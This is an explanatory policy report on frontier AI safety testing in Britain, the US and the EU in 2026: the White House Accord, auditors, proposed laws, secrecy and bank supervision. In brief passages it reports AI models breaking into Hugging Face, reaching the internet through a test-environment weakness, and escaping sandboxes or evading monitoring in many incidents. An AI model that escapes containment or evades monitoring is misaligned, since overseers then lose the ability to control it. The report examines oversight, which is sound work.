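By the autumn of 2026, neither Britain nor the United States had a law requiring developers to give government testers a model before its release, so testers depended on the developers' consent. After that summer's break-ins, legislators in both countries proposed to change this, while the Trump administration asked the companies to supervise themselves more closely.

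### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model during training and use, and keep it from hacking systems it should not touch
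- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is not a law. Trump called it "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes his praise for the companies' "tremendous self-policing". It carries no penalties, and companies do not have to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS noted. According to Business Standard, it includes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings.

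CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that the White House and the companies announced on 3 December. By 31 December each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced how it will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Outsiders may therefore learn by February that a company has an auditor, but they will learn the auditor's findings only if the company publishes them.

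The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A new federal task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, must report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the beginning of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Under its reported charter, the task force will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

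### Auditors hired by the company

An auditor under the accord assesses whether a company's controls work, while AISI and CAISI test what its models can do. A company might pass its audit and still own a model that would be very dangerous if someone stole it. A government hacking test would probably not have exposed the weakness in OpenAI's own test environment that let its models reach the internet in July.

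A hired auditor also depends on the company for access and usually for a fee. Chris Painter, president of METR, told Congress in September that METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR can publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but that nondisclosure agreements restrict what else it can discuss. Companies that can choose their auditor also have a reason to prefer a lenient one.

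Government testers do not need the company's money, and they can use secret intelligence about attackers. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But AISI, like METR, needs a company's invitation to test its models. A government agency may also have its own interests, as the NSA does when a model finds flaws the agency could use for spying.

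The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or a centre run by MITRE, as outside assessors for the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. The federation reads the order as letting the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors. These centres already do classified work and don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

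The plan would make the assessors independent of the companies but less independent of the government, because the Pentagon sponsors these centres and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The assessors could still find a badly designed task or an unreasonably small token budget. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get a model early. NIST could do this without revealing anything about the tests, and a hospital or a small utility could then find out whether it qualifies.

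### The case for voluntary testing

Voluntary agreements have given governments extensive access. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western developers (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). Developers have also supplied versions of their models without refusal training and met testers weekly to discuss weaknesses. A law could require developers to hand over their models, but it would be harder to write one that secured this kind of help.

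A company under a legal duty might do no more than the law requires. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this has already happened in California, where Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a state law and kept a separate policy for its own use.

Testing methods also change faster than statutes. A law written in 2025 might have set a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which AISI now knows is far too little for long tasks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in a plan for federal legislation rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would take years to create. This is a good reason for a law to leave the details to an agency that can update them, but a weaker reason for having no duty at all, since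 AISI and CAISI already run useful tests with imperfect methods.

Companies also worry about their secrets. The June order lets a developer set conditions on confidentiality and security before the government receives a model, and a developer that couldn't refuse screening would have less bargaining power.

The Trump administration's main argument is competition with China. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that strict rules could slow American companies. A 60-day review is long for this industry, at roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail the leading closed ones.

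But a developer that has to wait before releasing a model can still use those weeks to train the next one. Chinese developers also cannot train their own models on the unreleased model's answers while nobody outside the company can use it. The delay mainly reduces sales, and a company loses fewer sales to its rivals if they all have to wait. The argument holds only if the delay also slows research, perhaps because the company needs the revenue or feedback from users. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks tighter export controls on chips could preserve the American lead and give companies room to be more careful, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

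### The case for compulsion

A developer can refuse a voluntary test without legal penalty, as Anthropic did in September when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Anthropic may have been acting at the White House's request. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* treats the block as fact, though British ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access.

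By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and in November it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The episode is still a problem for supporters of a British law. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model and the British government ordered the company to hand it over, the company would probably obey its own government. A British duty would work better against a developer that wanted to skip testing only to release its model sooner.

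Companies are likely to rush, because one that stops to fix a problem may lose customers to one that does not. Amodei argues that one company backing away from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Developers told a committee of British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that their safety thresholds differ and that each developer judges for itself whether it has crossed its own (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

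A developer may also fail to notice a problem. In September, ten US House members from both parties pointed out that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They concluded that the country cannot rely on "self-selected public reporting" of such incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

The case for compulsory screening is weaker when nobody has decided what should happen after a bad result. AISI found a partial jailbreak of Fable 5 before its launch, and Anthropic launched anyway without breaking any rule. Requiring Anthropic to submit the model would not have changed that. Thezvi makes this objection to Amodei's proposals. The leading companies already test their models and let outsiders test them, so the harder question is who can act on the findings. Lawmakers therefore need to decide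 both whether developers must submit their models and which results must delay a release.

The United States has in practice stopped releases without settling whether screening should be public or compulsory. It used export controls to take Fable 5 offline, and GPT-5.6 was limited to approved customers at the government's request. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the administration is regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. In August five Democratic senators called this a "black-box" process and warned that it could drive customers to Chinese models, which American officials cannot switch off (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). They asked for a framework in law so that companies and their customers would know the rules.

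Contrary to the usual argument about competition, public and compulsory screening could help developers, because they can plan for a 30-day review with a known standard but not for an order that arrives on a Friday afternoon without reasons. Some developers may still prefer the present system, since most releases have gone ahead and the officials who can hold up a model can also clear it quickly.

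### Proposals for an American law

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration on 13 October. They said companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had escaped sandboxes, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. The figure covers much more than break-ins, so it is not a count of attacks. The senators asked for a larger budget and more experts for CAISI, and for faster work on safety standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They also wanted the Energy Department, its national laboratories, universities and qualified private evaluators to test models.

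In a second letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November, they asked NIST to write standards for AI agents that defend computer systems, with audits to check that organisations follow them. Both letters are mainly about what the government is able to do, which matters for any compulsory scheme because an agency without enough staff would review models slowly or superficially.

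Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, went further with the American AI Security Act, which they introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA their most capable models before release, and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological abilities. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an overworked agency hadn't finished testing it.

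Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests by qualified outside organisations and for an agency that could block or withdraw a model. He compared this to aircraft inspection (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

The usefulness of a power to block a release would depend on the evidence the law required. If the government had to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent, a result like the one from Zero Energy would not be enough. Such a result shows that a model can attack a certain kind of network, but not that anyone is about to use it that way. By the time the government had evidence of an imminent catastrophe, the model might already be public.

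On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation, which InfoCom summarises:

- developers assess the risks of training and internal use as well as of release
- government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out compulsory tests
- evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's
- a company waits 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors
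- the government can block training or use when a model's abilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not kept up

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one he recommends for everyone.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who could stop a release |
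|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor hired by each company | The company |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | Nobody, under the order itself |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | The government, unless it misses its deadline |
| Amodei's November principles | Government agencies or licensed outsiders | The government, when abilities outrun safeguards |

The government could also use its purchasing to press developers to accept screening without making it compulsory. In May Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to pass a security review to be eligible for federal contracts. The requirement would have applied only to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power for training, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI (CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*). A developer that did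 not want government business could still refuse.

Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November plan had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics thought it was too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

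Any plan from a leading developer raises a reasonable worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic can afford evaluators and legal staff that a new competitor cannot. But a company seeking protection from competitors would be unlikely to choose rules that let officials block its own models and leave its liability intact. Size thresholds like those in the May proposal would also spare small developers most of the cost.

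The voluntary system is open to the same objection. In September, 28 groups, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework for federal reviews. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies might enable regulatory capture (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy too. Under the accord, the six signatories write the safety standards for their own models.

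A law making screening compulsory would be hard to pass, even though Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects them to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that usually allow a bill to proceed. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reporting, have a better chance.

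### What secrecy protects

Secrecy keeps test tasks out of models' training data and stops attackers from learning which methods the government can recognise. The 28 groups conceded that some parts of the American framework might have to stay confidential, but they asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

The harm from publication depends on what the government publishes. The test tasks have to stay private. The rules of the process, such as who decides and how long it takes, would help an attacker very little. The threshold is a harder case, since a developer that knew it could aim for a score just below it. But the June order lets developers ask whether a model under development would qualify, so a company that asks about several versions can work out roughly where the threshold is, while competitors outside the scheme cannot.

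Publishing results also carries a risk, because a table of scores shows criminals which model to look for. That risk is greatest for open-weight models. Yet CAISI published detailed cyber results for three Chinese open-weight models between July and September, while the government has not named any covered frontier model. Developers' trade secrets explain part of this difference, but the risk of helping attackers does not explain it well.

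AISI shows how much a government can publish without giving away its tasks. Its reports name the model and usually give the number of attempts, the token budget and the conditions that made a test easier or harder. Readers can therefore calculate the uncertainty and challenge the conclusions. AISI also disclosed the router error in Zero Energy. If the NSA's benchmark contains a similar mistake, a company could lose weeks of sales or a dangerous model could avoid review, and no outsider could point out the mistake.

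AISI's openness has limits. Outsiders can check its reasoning but must trust the raw results, because nobody else can rerun its private tests. AISI also decides what to publish and when. It reported GPT-6 Astra's success in Zero Energy almost three months after the model's release, too late for the public to use the information to influence the launch.

The five Democratic senators suggested an unclassified answer with a classified annex, a format that would suit the American system better than total secrecy. The government could do the same for each review, publishing the model's name, the length of the review and the decision, and letting Congress and cleared assessors read the rest.

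### Britain and the European Union

Britain has been discussing compulsory testing for years. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law within a year that would make developers keep their voluntary agreements to submit models for testing. By March 2025 the chair of the Commons technology committee doubted that the law would come soon, and suspected that ministers did not want to annoy the Trump administration (Jackson (2025), *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*).

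There was still no such law at the end of November 2026. In August, Narayan said that the government would consider one if needed, but that public safety mattered more than "obsessing only with the mechanism" (ITPro, *Reports*). In October he announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. As announced, these would tell the government about failures but would not give AISI a right to test anything. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a private member's bill with a different aim, to ban artificial superintelligence.

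In November the Commons business, innovation, science and trade committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. It wants a new regulator that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training or testing, and delay or prohibit a release. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks are acceptable. Developers may speak more freely if AISI is kept separate from the regulator, because its testers could not punish them. The separation also avoids the American arrangement in which one agency may both set the standard and apply it.

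The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, protect the models and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train a model. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, ask for it to be restricted or withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

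Under the Act's original timetable, those enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The European law requires developers to test their models and allows officials to check that testing. Unlike the American bill, it does not require a government body to examine each model before its release.

### Bank supervisors regulate the targets

The European Central Bank (ECB) made demands of possible victims rather than developers. On 7 July it wrote to the 110 banks it supervises directly, including Deutsche Bank and BNP Paribas, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). It gave each bank until 31 October to submit a plan for defending itself against attackers who use AI. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked for faster repair of software flaws, better monitoring, checks on outside suppliers and the replacement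 of old systems. Banks were also advised to assume that intruders would get past their outer defences, as AISI does in most of its ranges.

The ECB's supervisors are to discuss each plan with the bank, follow its progress and compare plans across the industry. To free up staff, the ECB postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February. It planned no penalties for banks that fell short, but it could use the plans to target weak banks, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026). The Bank of England favoured a less prescriptive approach and set no comparable public deadline.

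Such regulation protects against models that screening cannot stop, including open-weight models and those that a developer never submitted, but it works only as fast as banks can change their systems. On 16 November the ECB warned that AI could give attackers an advantage by making attacks cheaper while the cost of protection rises, and that even well-defended banks face risks from unequal access to advanced models (EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026)). A European bank that wants an unreleased American model for its own defence must get onto a list of trusted partners, and the American government has published no criteria for choosing those partners.
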